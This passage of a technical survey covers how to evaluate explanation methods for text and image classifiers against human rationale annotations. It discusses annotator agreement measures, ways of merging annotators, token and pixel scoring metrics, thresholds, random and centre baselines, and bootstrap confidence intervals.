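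Annotators may also work carelessly. Chiang and Lee warned crowdworkers that they would reject any submission with no marked words. Even so, about 17% of the CoS-E submissions were empty when workers needed an approval rate above 80% on earlier tasks, compared with 1.7% when they needed a rate above 95%. Some workers in every group marked only the first word or scattered marks at random.

These problems are hard to check for in ERASER. Chiang and Lee found that the three sets of rationales DeYoung and colleagues collected come with details of the workers and their pay, but not the full instructions. The other four datasets come with detailed instructions but little information about the workers.

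### Labels without words to mark

Some labels are correct because something is missing from the text. A Wikipedia comment belongs to the class "no attack" because it contains no attack, so annotators have nothing to highlight. In WikiAttack, Carton and colleagues found that rationales cover 35% of the text in personal attacks but less than 5% in other comments, where the right annotation is usually empty.

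Neutral pairs in e-SNLI have a similar problem, because the reason for the label is a lack of information. Annotators marked about 16% of the words in these pairs, compared with nearly 40% when the first sentence entailed the second. According to Wiegreffe and Marasović, annotators marked words only as a step towards writing an explanation, and only the written explanation justifies the neutral label. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* excluded neutral examples from its sentiment data on the grounds that the marking task was ill-defined for them.

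When the human mask is empty, every highlighted word counts as an error, so a method that always returns the five highest-scoring words gets zero, whatever the model relied on. Tests of faithfulness can also go wrong. Carton and colleagues describe a classifier that predicted "no attack" when given no text, so an empty rationale seemed sufficient for that prediction although it explained nothing. The evaluator should leave such labels out or report them separately, as with molecules whose masks are empty.

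Texts can also contain evidence against their label. Sullivan and colleagues asked some participants to mark words that suggested the opposite of the label they had chosen, and the median participant marked 3.5% to 4.8% of each text. Sometimes the same word was evidence for both labels, as in "not very interesting", which is negative even though "interesting" alone is positive. Ordinary rationales leave out evidence for the other label, so if an explanation method gives such evidence negative scores, the evaluator should compare only the positive scores with the mask.

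### Measuring agreement between annotators

Suppose two people each mark 10 words in a review of 100 words, and five of the words are the same. They agree on 90 words, five that both marked and 85 that neither did. But two people who each marked 10 words at random would agree on about 82, because 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

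Krippendorff's alpha does much the same with disagreement:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement.

The two people disagree on 10% of the words. The expected disagreement is how often two decisions drawn at random from all 200 of their yes-or-no decisions would differ, which is about 18% of the time. Alpha is therefore about 0.45. Kappa compares two people (Fleiss' kappa is a version for larger groups), while alpha works for any number of annotators, even if some skipped some texts.

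The correction matters most when marks are rare. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020), two annotators agreed 98.99% of the time on whether a rare tag applied, but their kappa was almost zero. *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023) treats such results as a paradox and recommends also reporting raw agreement and Gwet's AC1, which stays high in these cases. For rationales, AC1 overstates agreement. It would be 0.88 for the two people above, who share only half of their marked words, because the many words that neither marked raise the score. Counting characters instead of marked spans can also inflate agreement, as *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (2022) notes, because unmarked characters count as agreement.

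Researchers disagree about whether to use kappa. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark in which annotators mark passages of news articles that could trigger cognitive biases, uses the F1 score instead. F1 combines precision and recall and ignores words that neither annotator marked. The paper's reason is that when annotators can mark any stretch of text, there is no fixed list of alternatives from which to calculate chance agreement. Brandl and Eberle prefer kappa because they find its scores lower but more robust. *Estimating Agreement by Chance for Sequence Annotation* (2024) calls calculating chance agreement for marked spans an open problem.

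When the unit is a word, kappa is easy to compute, but it treats neighbouring words as separate decisions even if the annotator marked them with a single drag. In practice, kappa and F1 are often close. The two people above have an F1 of 0.5 and a kappa of 0.44. If their marks were the same but the text were 1,000 words long, F1 would still be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.49. The two measures differ more when annotators mark a large part of the text.

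Verbal ratings of agreement are less useful because their cut-offs don't reflect how the researchers set up the comparison, which can change the result considerably. On a common scale quoted in *Explanation Needs in App Reviews*, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls values above 0.6 generally acceptable.

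### Why published agreement figures are hard to compare

DeYoung and colleagues report a kappa of 0.71 for the exhaustive Movie Reviews rationales, while Sullivan and colleagues found an alpha of about 0.3 for similar texts. Part of the gap arises because Sullivan and colleagues compared participants with one another, whereas DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator with a majority vote that included that annotator's own marks.

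With only two annotators, the "majority" was probably the words that both had marked. The reported recall of 0.989 supports this, since each annotator's marks always include every word that both marked. In the earlier example, each person's kappa would be 0.64 when measured against the five words they both marked, but it is only 0.44 when measured against the other person's marks.

The reported precision of 0.693 is a rough measure of direct agreement, suggesting that one annotator also marked about 69% of the words the other marked. If each marked between a fifth and two fifths of the text, their kappa with each other would be about 0.5 to 0.6, still well above 0.3. The remaining gap may be due to the choice of annotators and texts, because DeYoung and colleagues checked their annotators' work on a trial set of six documents, while Sullivan and colleagues deliberately included ambiguous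 reviews.

The table shows how much the comparisons vary. The first six figures come from DeYoung and colleagues, and the next two come from Muscato and colleagues.

| Rationales | Agreement | Who was compared |
|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews, exhaustive | κ = 0.71 | Each of two annotators with their majority |
| BoolQ, exhaustive | κ = 0.62 | Each of three annotators with their majority |
| e-SNLI | κ = 0.74 | Each of three annotators with their majority |
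| CoS-E | κ = 0.62 | ERASER's team with the existing rationales |
| MultiRC | κ = 0.73 | ERASER's team with the existing rationales |
| FEVER | κ = 0.85 | ERASER's team with the existing rationales, on 24 documents |
| HateXplain | α = 0.49 | Three crowdworkers with one another |
| HateBRXplain | α = 0.62 | Two experts with each other |
| Ten film reviews | α = 0.28 to 0.35 | Sullivan and colleagues' participants with one another |

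Agreement is also easier to reach in FEVER and MultiRC because their annotators marked whole sentences, so they could not disagree about where a phrase begins or ends. Evidence Inference has no agreement figure because only one medical professional marked each document.

*Learning to Explain* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.84 for film review sentences, but its two annotators verified rationales that a language model had produced. Two people can easily accept the same suggestion even if they would have marked different words themselves.

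Zaidan and colleagues used a more lenient measure in 2007. Two paid students and two of the researchers marked phrases in film reviews. A phrase counted as shared if another annotator had marked any part of it.

| Annotator | Phrases per review | Also marked by A1 | By A2 | By AX | By AY | By anyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 5.02 | – | 69.6% | 63.0% | 80.1% | 91.4% |
| A2 | 10.14 | 42.3% | – | 50.2% | 67.8% | 80.9% |
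| AX | 6.52 | 49.0% | 68.0% | – | 79.9% | 90.9% |
| AY | 11.36 | 39.7% | 56.2% | 49.3% | – | 75.5% |

AY marked 80.1% of A1's phrases, but A1 marked only 39.7% of AY's, mainly because AY marked more than twice as many. The percentages in the last column are high, but they are not corrected for chance, and two long phrases count as a match if they share a single word. In a few cases, the annotators used the same words as evidence for opposite labels. For example, AX marked part of a sentence beginning "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as a reason to call the review positive, while AY marked some of the same words as a reason to call it negative.

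### Merging several annotators into one reference

Low agreement can reflect mistakes, but people also reach the same label for different reasons. In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), annotators judged whether a statement followed from a text, then from an image, and explained both answers in writing. In 157 of 850 pairs of answers, the same person gave the same label both times but a different reason. The researchers chose examples where the pattern of disagreement had changed between text and image, so the share is probably lower in ordinary data. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) found that people who reasoned the same way were likely to choose the same label, but a shared label was a weaker sign of shared reasoning.

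A second round of annotation can help separate mistakes from real differences. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) uses a dataset in which annotators wrote 1,933 explanations for their labels, then judged whether each explanation, including their own, plausibly supported its label. Annotators could judge marked words in the same way. If they accept a rationale they wouldn't have chosen themselves, researchers have little reason to discard it.

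But most evaluations need a single reference, and how they merge the rationales determines how much of the disagreement remains. Muscato and colleagues give the example of a HateXplain post that insults people who support immigration. Three annotators marked its words as follows.

| Words | Annotators who marked them | Majority mask | Union | Graded value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| immigration, islamic, progressives, globalists | 3 | Yes | Yes | 1.00 |
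| illegal, liberal | 2 | Yes | Yes | 0.67 |
| culture, refugees, idiot | 1 | No | Yes | 0.33 |

Two annotators labeled the post hate speech. The third labeled it merely offensive and was the only one to mark "idiot". The majority mask therefore leaves out the word that is probably the clearest evidence for the third annotator's label.

The union keeps every annotator's evidence, but also every careless mark, and it grows as more people annotate the text. Graded values distinguish a word that everyone marked from one that a single person marked. They suit methods that give each word a score, though with three annotators they have only four possible levels. One can also compare the explanation with each annotator's marks separately and keep the best match, as Chiang and Lee did. This is fair to an explanation that agrees with one person's reasoning, but the score tends to rise with the number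 of annotators, so scores aren't comparable between datasets that have different numbers of annotators.

For a dataset such as HateXplain, it makes sense to report results against both the majority mask and the union of the annotators' masks. If two explanation methods swap ranks between the two, their ranking depends on how annotator disagreement is handled.

### Training models on merged rationales

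Muscato and colleagues also tested how the merging rule affects a model that learns from the rationales. They used HateXplain, where annotators' agreement on labels had an alpha of 0.42, and HateBRXplain, where the alpha was 0.75. They trained classifiers with two existing methods. Supervised Rational Attention (SRA) trains a classifier to predict the labels and, at the same time, to match its attention weights to human rationales. Masked Rationale Prediction (MRP) first trains a model to fill in hidden parts of the rationales, then trains it on the labels. For the rationales, they used majority masks, unions, randomly sampled tokens, every token in the post, or graded values.

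The explanations were the models' attention weights. The table gives the results for SRA, with token F1 for the highlighted words and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) for the ranking of all words. The two graded rows use different formulas to penalise mismatches between attention and rationale during training.

| Rationales used in training | English F1 | English AUPRC | Portuguese F1 | Portuguese AUPRC |
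|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.745 | 0.831 |
| Union | 0.612 | 0.764 | 0.556 | 0.763 |
| Random tokens | 0.635 | 0.681 | 0.535 | 0.694 |
| Graded, KL divergence | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.655 | 0.814 |
| Graded, soft loss | 0.474 | 0.725 | 0.322 | 0.663 |

The table only partly supports Muscato and colleagues' conclusion that graded and other less strict representations generally work better. Graded values gave the best results in English, but only with one of the two formulas, and the majority mask was best in Portuguese, where annotators agreed more. With MRP in English, the best graded version had a higher F1 than the majority version (0.552 against 0.504) but a much lower AUPRC (0.435 against 0.745).

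The study used a single random seed, so small differences mean little. In English, even training on random tokens gave an F1 close to that of the majority mask. The results are more convincing for labels than for explanations. Graded training brought SRA's predicted probabilities closer to the spread of the annotators' labels in both languages, more so in English.

The merging rule can also change which words a model appears to use. For the post about immigration, the SRA model trained on majority masks highlighted exactly the six majority words and classified the post as hate speech. A model trained on graded values highlighted all nine words and classified it as offensive.

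In a small follow-up, five people from varied backgrounds rated explanations of 40 English posts on a scale of 1 to 5, and their agreement was low. For one post about girls joining the Boy Scouts, two people rated the explanation's plausibility 4, and the others rated it 3, 2 and 1. All five also rated faithfulness, but these ratings measure only how faithful an explanation seemed to them.

### Whether annotators' backgrounds change what they mark

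*Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* is the main study of this question for marked words. It covers film reviews, customer reviews and commonsense questions. Its 744 annotators belonged to six groups, one for each combination of two age ranges and three ethnicities (Black, Latino and White). One person from each group annotated each text, and the study compared rationales only on texts that all six had labelled the same way.

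White annotators' rationales were on average the most similar to those of other groups. Young Black annotators agreed least with the other groups on the two sentiment datasets, but not on the commonsense questions. The researchers also compared the rationales with explanations of 16 language models' predictions. On sentiment, the explanations generally matched older annotators better than younger ones of the same ethnicity, except for White annotators on one dataset. The average gap in token F1 between the best-matched and worst-matched groups was 0.054, and the average score was 0.29. This gap is small in absolute terms but large enough to affect a close comparison between models.

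The study can't show how much of the disagreement is due to background, because only one person from each group annotated each text. It can't test, for example, whether two young Black annotators agree with each other more than with anyone else. The researchers also excluded many people whose stated ethnicity differed from their recruitment records. These were often Latino participants who identified as White, and the researchers acknowledge that such answers need not be errors.

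Research on whether annotators' backgrounds affect their labels gives mixed results. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found that annotators' demographics had much less effect on labels than the content of the tweets. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes earlier work in which single attributes such as age did not help predict people's labels, but reports that combinations did. Neither result necessarily applies to rationales, because people who agree on a label often mark different words. Testing the effect of background on rationales would require at least two annotators from each group for every text.

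## Scoring a model's explanation against the annotation

Once the evaluator has a reference annotation, which may require merging several people's marks, scoring an explanation takes four steps. The evaluator first aligns the explanation with the annotation so that both use the same units, then either picks a threshold or treats the explanation's scores as a ranking. The third step is to compute the agreement, and the fourth is to compare it with what trivial explanations would get, because a raw agreement score means little on its own.

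### Aligning the explanation with the annotation

For text, token scores are usually combined into word scores, for example by taking the maximum, as *Learning to Explain* does. Gradient methods need an extra step first, because a language model represents each token by several hundred numbers and the method scores each one. In *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) tried reducing these scores to one per token either by adding them up or by measuring their overall size regardless of sign. For plain gradients on film reviews, average precision (defined below) was 0.340 with the sum and 0.392 with the size. For integrated gradients, the sum was slightly better. A paper that reports a result for "the gradient method" should therefore say how it combined these scores.

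For images, the explanation often has a lower resolution than the mask. The heatmaps from CAM, a forerunner of Grad-CAM, were only seven pixels on their shorter side in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016). The evaluator has to enlarge such a heatmap to the size of the mask, which blurs the heatmap's edges.

### Scoring a set of selected tokens

Suppose a text has ten tokens and people marked tokens 3, 4 and 8. An explanation method ranks token 4 highest, followed by 3, 6 and 8. If the evaluator keeps the top three, the model rationale is tokens 3, 4 and 6.

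Let *H* be the set of tokens that people marked and *M* the set that the method selected. |*M* ∩ *H*| is the number of tokens in both sets, here two, and |*M* ∪ *H*| is the number in at least one of them, here four. The usual scores are:

precision = |*M* ∩ *H*| / |*M*| = 2/3 = 0.67

recall = |*M* ∩ *H*| / |*H*| = 2/3 = 0.67

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.67

IoU = |*M* ∩ *H*| / |*M* ∪ *H*| = 2/4 = 0.50

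For any single text, F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). The two scores therefore rank explanations of that text in the same order, so reporting both adds little.

None of these scores depends on whether the selected tokens form phrases, so DeYoung and colleagues also use a span F1, which they call IOU F1. It treats each unbroken run of tokens as one span and counts a model span as correct if its IoU with some human span is above 0.5. In the example, the human spans are tokens 3–4 and token 8, and the model spans are tokens 3–4 and token 6. One of the two model spans is correct and the method found one of the two human spans, so precision, recall and span F1 are all 0.50. The method would get no credit for finding only one word of a two-word phrase, because the IoU would be exactly 0.5.

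One model can score higher than another on token F1 but lower on span F1. On Movie Reviews, DeYoung and colleagues tested a model in which one network selects words and another predicts from them.

| Training | Token F1 | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.322 | 0.012 |
| Labels and human rationales | 0.285 | 0.124 |

The model trained only on labels had the higher token F1 but almost never matched a whole phrase, presumably because it selected scattered words.

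The name "IoU F1" is ambiguous. Muscato and colleagues use it for the overlap between all the tokens the model selected and all the tokens people marked, without dividing them into spans. Both versions give 0.50 in the ten-token example, but they would differ for most texts.

Papers also differ in how they combine results across texts. *Learning to Explain* adds up the correct and incorrect tokens over the whole dataset before computing F1, while others compute F1 for each text and take the average. Pooling the tokens gives more weight to texts with long rationales. Suppose a method selects exactly the three marked words in one text, but in another it selects 30 words, of which only six are among the 30 that people marked. The average F1 is (1.0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.60, while the pooled F1 is 9/33, or 0.27.

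### Scoring a ranking

Average precision avoids the need to choose a threshold. The evaluator goes down the method's ranking, records the precision at each marked token, and averages the results. In the example, the marked tokens are in first, second and fourth place:

average precision = (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4) / 3 = 0.92.

This is much higher than the F1 of 0.67 because the method ranked token 8 just below the cut-off, which lowers F1 a lot but a ranking-based score only slightly.

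The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every possible threshold, and average precision is one way to compute the area under it (AUPRC). Some software joins the points with straight lines instead, which gives 0.90 here. The difference is usually small, but it is large when many tokens have the same score, as with the suspicious Grad-CAM result on film review graphs. Average precision is the safer choice because an explanation that gives every token the same score gets only the share of tokens that people marked.

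*Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) uses AUPRC as its main measure of plausibility because people mark few tokens, and adds an IoU-based F1 to check the selected tokens. This combination is sensible for most text datasets.

### Choosing a threshold

Highlighting words for a user requires a cut-off on the explanation's scores, and the choice of cut-off can matter more than the choice of explanation method. *Learning to Explain* trains a small network, ExpNet, on human and machine-made rationales to predict which words people would mark. The paper compares ExpNet with twelve existing methods on CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. For the existing methods, it selects the 15 highest-scoring words in each sentence because the training rationales, written by a language model, averaged 15 words.

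This cut-off selected far too many words in CoLA's short sentences. Five of the methods had a recall of exactly 1, and all twelve had a precision of about 0.2 and an F1 between 0.32 and 0.36. Selecting every word would give an F1 of about 0.35, so the scores show almost nothing about the methods. ExpNet used its own cut-off and reached an F1 of 0.47. However, some gradient-based methods ranked the words slightly better than ExpNet, as measured by the area under the ROC curve, so at least part of ExpNet's lead in F1 probably came from the cut-off.

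Research on finding objects with the heatmaps of ordinary image classifiers has the same problem. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020) found that the best threshold varied greatly between datasets and network designs, whereas methods differed little on measures that don't depend on a single threshold. A new method can therefore seem better just because its scores suit the threshold. For example, *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020) notes that the ACoL method tends to produce flatter maps than the others.

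Choosing the best threshold for each method is fairer, but it requires annotations. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) warns that using the reference boxes to choose thresholds overestimates performance. The evaluator should at least choose the threshold on separate annotated examples and apply it unchanged to the test set.

Another option is to select as many tokens as people marked in each text, as *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* does. Precision, recall and F1 are then equal, and no method gains from selecting more or fewer tokens than another. This works well for comparing methods, but it overstates how useful they would be in practice, where nobody knows in advance how many tokens a person would mark.

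### Scoring an image

IoU, precision and recall work the same way for images, with pixels instead of tokens. In Saliency-Bench, Zhang and colleagues turn each saliency map into a mask with a threshold *θ*, compute its IoU with the annotation, and average the results over images. Their main text doesn't give the value of *θ*, so anyone comparing a new method with their results should rerun the old methods too.

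The pointing game needs no threshold. It counts a hit if the highest-scoring pixel falls inside the human mask, and the score is

pointing accuracy = hits / (hits + misses).

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* introduced this test. The original version computes accuracy for each object class and then averages over classes. Saliency-Bench averages over images instead, which gives common classes more weight. The original also counts a point within 15 pixels of the object as a hit, to be fair to coarse heatmaps. That margin would be too lenient for small targets, since it expands a 20-by-20-pixel target to 50 by 50, more than six times the area.

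Mask size strongly affects all these scores. A mask of a large animal might cover 40% of an image, for example, while a mask of a lesion might cover 2%.

| Explanation | Measure | 40% mask | 2% mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights the whole image | IoU | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Points at a random pixel | Pointing accuracy | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Highlights random pixels, as many as the mask has | IoU | 0.25 | 0.01 |
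| Highlights nothing | 1 − mean absolute error | 0.60 | 0.98 |

An IoU of 0.40 is worthless for the animal but impressive for the lesion, so scores on different datasets are not comparable unless each comes with its baselines. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the same point about explanations of electrical signals, where a high IoU is trivial to achieve when a disturbance lasts for almost the whole recording but hard when it is a brief spike.

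The last row of the table uses the measure that Mohseni and colleagues chose for their graded masks. They average the absolute difference between the map and the mask over all pixels, which avoids a threshold and keeps the graded values. But when the target is small, a blank map matches the mask at nearly every pixel, so its average error is very low. Mohseni and colleagues also report the errors inside and outside the object separately, which would show the blank map's high error inside the object.

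*Attention IoU* (2025) proposes an IoU for graded maps that first rescales each map so its values sum to one. The score is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps that don't overlap, and it doesn't change if both maps grow or shrink together. This is useful when the reference is an averaged mask, because ordinary IoU would need a second threshold for how many people must have marked a pixel.

### Random and trivial baselines

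For text, the simplest baseline assigns each token a random score. DeYoung and colleagues ran it ten times on each ERASER dataset and averaged the results. The values below are AUPRC.

| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.506 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| BoolQ | 0.525 | 0.072 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.417 | 0.385 | 0.280 | 0.259 |
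| FEVER | 0.235 | 0.232 | 0.291 | 0.244 |
| MultiRC | 0.244 | 0.224 | 0.208 | 0.186 |
| CoS-E | 0.606 | 0.585 | 0.544 | 0.594 |
| e-SNLI | 0.395 | 0.416 | 0.513 | 0.357 |

LIME's highest score was on CoS-E, but random importance scores did better there. They also beat attention and gradients on FEVER. LIME clearly beat chance only on e-SNLI and, by a smaller margin, on FEVER.

Evaluators should run the random baseline instead of estimating its result from the share of marked tokens. In the ten-token example, people marked 30% of the tokens, but a random order would have an average precision of 0.45, because ranking a marked token first by chance raises the score a lot in a short text. This effect is too small to explain the random score of 0.594 on CoS-E, since a text of 28 tokens with seven marked should give about 0.33. The scores may have covered only the question, where the marks are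 denser, and not the answer options. Someone who assumed a chance level of 0.33 would have thought LIME's 0.544 was a good result, although it is below the random score.

Attention's lead on Evidence Inference and BoolQ is probably not real. People marked 1.3% of the text in Evidence Inference. If the software joined the points with straight lines, giving every token the same score would produce an area of (1 + 0.013)/2, or 0.507. Attention scored 0.506. The same calculation for BoolQ gives 0.533, close to attention's 0.525. The attention weights may have been nearly equal across these very long texts. A constant explanation would therefore be a useful second baseline.

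Selecting every word is a third baseline, and it scores surprisingly well on F1. Brinner and Zarrieß tested ten explanation methods, counting variants separately, on Movie Reviews with exhaustive rationales, which cover 31.4% of the words. The methods' token F1 ranged from 0.425 to 0.473. Selecting every word would beat them all with an F1 of about 0.48, from a precision of 0.314 and a recall of 1. The methods did find some of the evidence, since their average precision ranged from 0.340 to 0.469, against about 0.31 for ranking the words randomly. Their span F1 ranged from 0.036 to 0.163, while selecting the whole review as one span would score close to zero.

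Published baselines can contain errors. *Learning to Explain* reports a random-baseline F1 of 0.258 for film reviews, 0.387 for CoLA and 0.293 for HateXplain. But its appendix lists those three numbers as the random baseline's F1, precision and recall on film reviews. The CoLA and HateXplain baseline scores are therefore unreliable, and it's unclear whether SHAP, which scored 0.276 on HateXplain, did better than chance.

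Other sets of photographs besides VQA-HAT need a centre baseline. *Corner Cases* (2025) found that the object of interest is in the centre of most ImageNet images. For the pointing game, the baseline is the middle pixel. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* reports the following accuracies for explanations of the network CNN-S on two collections of photographs. In the difficult images, the target covers less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other kind of object is present.

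| Method | PASCAL VOC, all | PASCAL VOC, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle pixel | 69.5% | 42.6% | 27.7% | 19.4% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 68.1% | 41.3% | 32.5% | 24.0% |
| Gradient | 78.6% | 59.8% | 38.7% | 30.1% |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 78.7% | 61.7% | 43.0% | 37.0% |

Layer-wise relevance propagation found the object 68.1% of the time on PASCAL VOC, slightly less often than a baseline that always points at the middle of the image. On COCO its accuracy was less than half as high, but it beat the baseline. The two best methods scored almost the same on the full PASCAL VOC set and differed more on the difficult COCO images.

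For IoU and other measures that need a whole map, the evaluator can use a blob that fades with distance from the middle. *On Label Granularity and Object Localization* (2022) gives a formula for the pixel in row *i* and column *j* of a square image with *m* pixels per side:

*C*(*i*, *j*) = exp(−[(*i* − (*m* − 1)/2)² + (*j* − (*m* − 1)/2)²] / 2*σ*²).

It uses *m* = 224 and *σ* = 56, then rescales the values to run from 0 to 1. *Human versus Computer Vision* (2026), which compares models with human gaze, uses a similar map and reports each model's margin over it. Reporting a margin is useful for explanations too, because readers can see how much a method adds.

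In some datasets the targets are usually in the same off-centre place. *XRF-to-Optical Field-of-View Localization with Vision Language Models* (2026), a study of locating one scientific image within another, tests a baseline that always puts its box at the average position of the correct boxes, as well as random and centred boxes. A fixed position would be a sensible baseline for chest X-rays, since the heart is in roughly the same place in every image.

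A whole-object baseline uses the object's outline as if it were the explanation. If people marked the face of a cat, an explanation method should score higher than the outline of the whole cat before anyone concludes that the method found the features people consider important. This baseline would always score 1 on datasets such as Pet-XAI, whose reference masks are object outlines, so it is not useful there.

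### When two measures disagree

Zhang and colleagues tested six methods on Environment-XAI, where the task is to tell natural scenes from urban ones. The results for ResNet-18, a standard image network, show how much the methods' ranking can depend on the measure.

| Method | IoU | Pointing accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.543 | 0.362 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.536 | 0.281 |
| Input × gradient | 0.457 | 0.301 |
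| Occlusion | 0.381 | 0.460 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.366 | 0.478 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.363 | 0.422 |

The three methods with the highest IoU have the three lowest pointing accuracies. Integrated gradients is second by IoU and last by pointing, while Grad-CAM is fifth by IoU and first by pointing. The rankings can differ this much because IoU depends on the whole highlighted area, while the pointing game depends only on the highest-scoring pixel. Integrated gradients scores each pixel separately, so its highest-scoring pixel can be an isolated one outside the marked area. Grad-CAM produces a smooth blob, whose peak may be in the right place even if the blob is the wrong size.

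On the full benchmark with the same network, the two measures agree on the best method for only four of the eight datasets.

| Dataset | Highest IoU | Highest pointing accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gender-XAI | Integrated gradients, 0.344 | RISE, 0.331 |
| Environment-XAI | RISE, 0.543 | Grad-CAM, 0.478 |
| Disease-XAI | Occlusion, 0.150 | Occlusion, 0.290 |
| Cancer-XAI | RISE, 0.115 | RISE, 0.245 |
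| Security-XAI | Occlusion, 0.167 | Grad-CAM, 0.698 |
| Pet-XAI | RISE, 0.186 | RISE, 0.374 |
| Action-XAI | RISE, 0.441 | RISE, 0.430 |
| Object-XAI | RISE, 0.543 | Integrated gradients, 0.330 |

Zhang and colleagues' written summary sometimes contradicts their tables, which are the better source. For example, they write that Grad-CAM tends to find the relevant regions in Disease-XAI and Cancer-XAI better than the other methods, but for ResNet-18 it has the lowest IoU of the six on both datasets. They also quote 0.2859 as an IoU for Grad-CAM++ on Gender-XAI, but the table lists it as a pointing accuracy.

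The pointing accuracies look doubtful. If a highlighted area has an IoU of 0.5 with the mask, at least half of its pixels must be inside the mask. On Object-XAI, all six methods have an average IoU of about 0.5 or more, so a highlighted pixel picked at random would hit the object at least about half the time. Yet the highest-scoring pixel reportedly hit it only 22% to 33% of the time. On Cancer-XAI, some methods' accuracies differ by less than 0.01, although one image in the 54-image test set should change the accuracy by almost 0.02. The scores may be averages over several runs, or the code may differ from the published formula. Evaluators should recompute them before relying on the rankings.

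*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* reports a more convincing reversal. The basic method traces a prediction back through the network to the pixels that contributed to it. The contrastive version subtracts the map for "not a zebra" from the map for "zebra", which leaves the most distinctive parts. With the GoogleNet network, the contrastive version was better at pointing on PASCAL VOC, at 85.1% against 79.3%. But it was worse at drawing a box around the main object in ImageNet photographs, failing 57.0% of the time against 38.7% for the basic version. A map of only the most distinctive parts is good for pointing but probably gives a box that is too small.

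The intended use should determine the main measure. Pointing accuracy suits a radiologist who will check the brightest spot, while IoU suits someone who needs the full extent of a tumour. Evaluators should choose the main measure before seeing any results, so that they aren't tempted to pick the one that favours a preferred method.

### Human scores as a reference point

An explanation's score is meaningful only if it beats a baseline. Agreement between people gives a rough upper limit on the score one can expect. DeYoung and colleagues report token F1 both for annotators and for models that select a rationale.

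| Dataset | Annotators | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.617 | 0.134 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| FEVER | 0.871 | 0.812 |
| MultiRC | 0.749 | 0.456 |
| CoS-E | 0.654 | 0.519 |
| e-SNLI | 0.799 | 0.701 |

A token F1 of 0.52 on CoS-E is closer to human agreement than 0.46 on MultiRC, but readers can't tell this from the scores alone. The human scores for BoolQ, Movie Reviews and e-SNLI are somewhat too high because each annotator's own marks helped form the majority reference. A fairer comparison builds the reference from all but one annotator, then scores both that annotator and the model's explanation against it.

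For images, the radiologists' hit rates in CheXlocalize serve the same purpose. *MedicalPatchNet* presents a self-explaining chest X-ray classifier and reports its hit rates next to the radiologists'. Human agreement is not a strict upper limit, however, because a method that predicts what most people would mark can agree with the majority better than a typical individual does.

### Confidence intervals

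The bootstrap gives a confidence interval for any of these measures. The evaluator draws a new test set of the same size from the original, allowing repeats, computes the score, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the scores form the interval. *Deep learning for distinguishing normal versus abnormal chest radiographs* used 1,000 resamples of whole images for its classification results. Evaluators of explanations should also resample whole images or texts, because neighbouring pixels or words are not independent, and resampling them separately would usually make the interval too narrow.

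Small test sets give wide confidence intervals. With Cancer-XAI's roughly 42 tumour images, a pointing accuracy of 0.25 has a 95% interval of about 0.12 to 0.38, which includes the reported scores of all six methods (0.139 to 0.245).

To compare two methods, the evaluator should compute the difference between their scores on each resampled test set and check whether the interval for that difference includes zero. Checking whether their separate intervals overlap is too cautious, because both methods usually score poorly on the same examples. On CoLA, *Learning to Explain* reports an F1 of 0.468 ± 0.079 for ExpNet and 0.356 ± 0.056 for Grad-CAM. These intervals overlap slightly, but ExpNet could still be reliably better on the same sentences. Even if the interval for the difference excluded zero, it would account only for the choice of sentences, not for the cut-off used to score Grad-CAM,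 which selected nearly every word.

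## Deciding what a high or low agreement score means

An explanation may have a low agreement score because it is wrong about the model, because the model relies on evidence that people didn't mark, or because the annotation is poor. A high score may mean that the explanation is faithful, but it can also occur because the method highlights prominent objects whatever the model does, or because the model learned in training to imitate human rationales.

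The agreement score can't distinguish these causes, so the evaluator needs further tests.

| Score | Possible causes | Test | Result if A | Result if B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A: bad explanation method; B: model uses other evidence | Remove the highlighted words, then instead remove as many human-marked words | The human-marked words matter more | The highlighted words matter more |
| Low | A: bad explanation method; B: poor annotation | Have new annotators mark all the evidence | Score stays low | Score rises |
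| Low | A: model uses other evidence; B: poor annotation | Ask people whether the highlighted words support the label | They say no | They say yes |
| High | A: faithful explanation; B: method drawn to objects | Replace the model's learned weights with random numbers | Map changes | Map barely changes |
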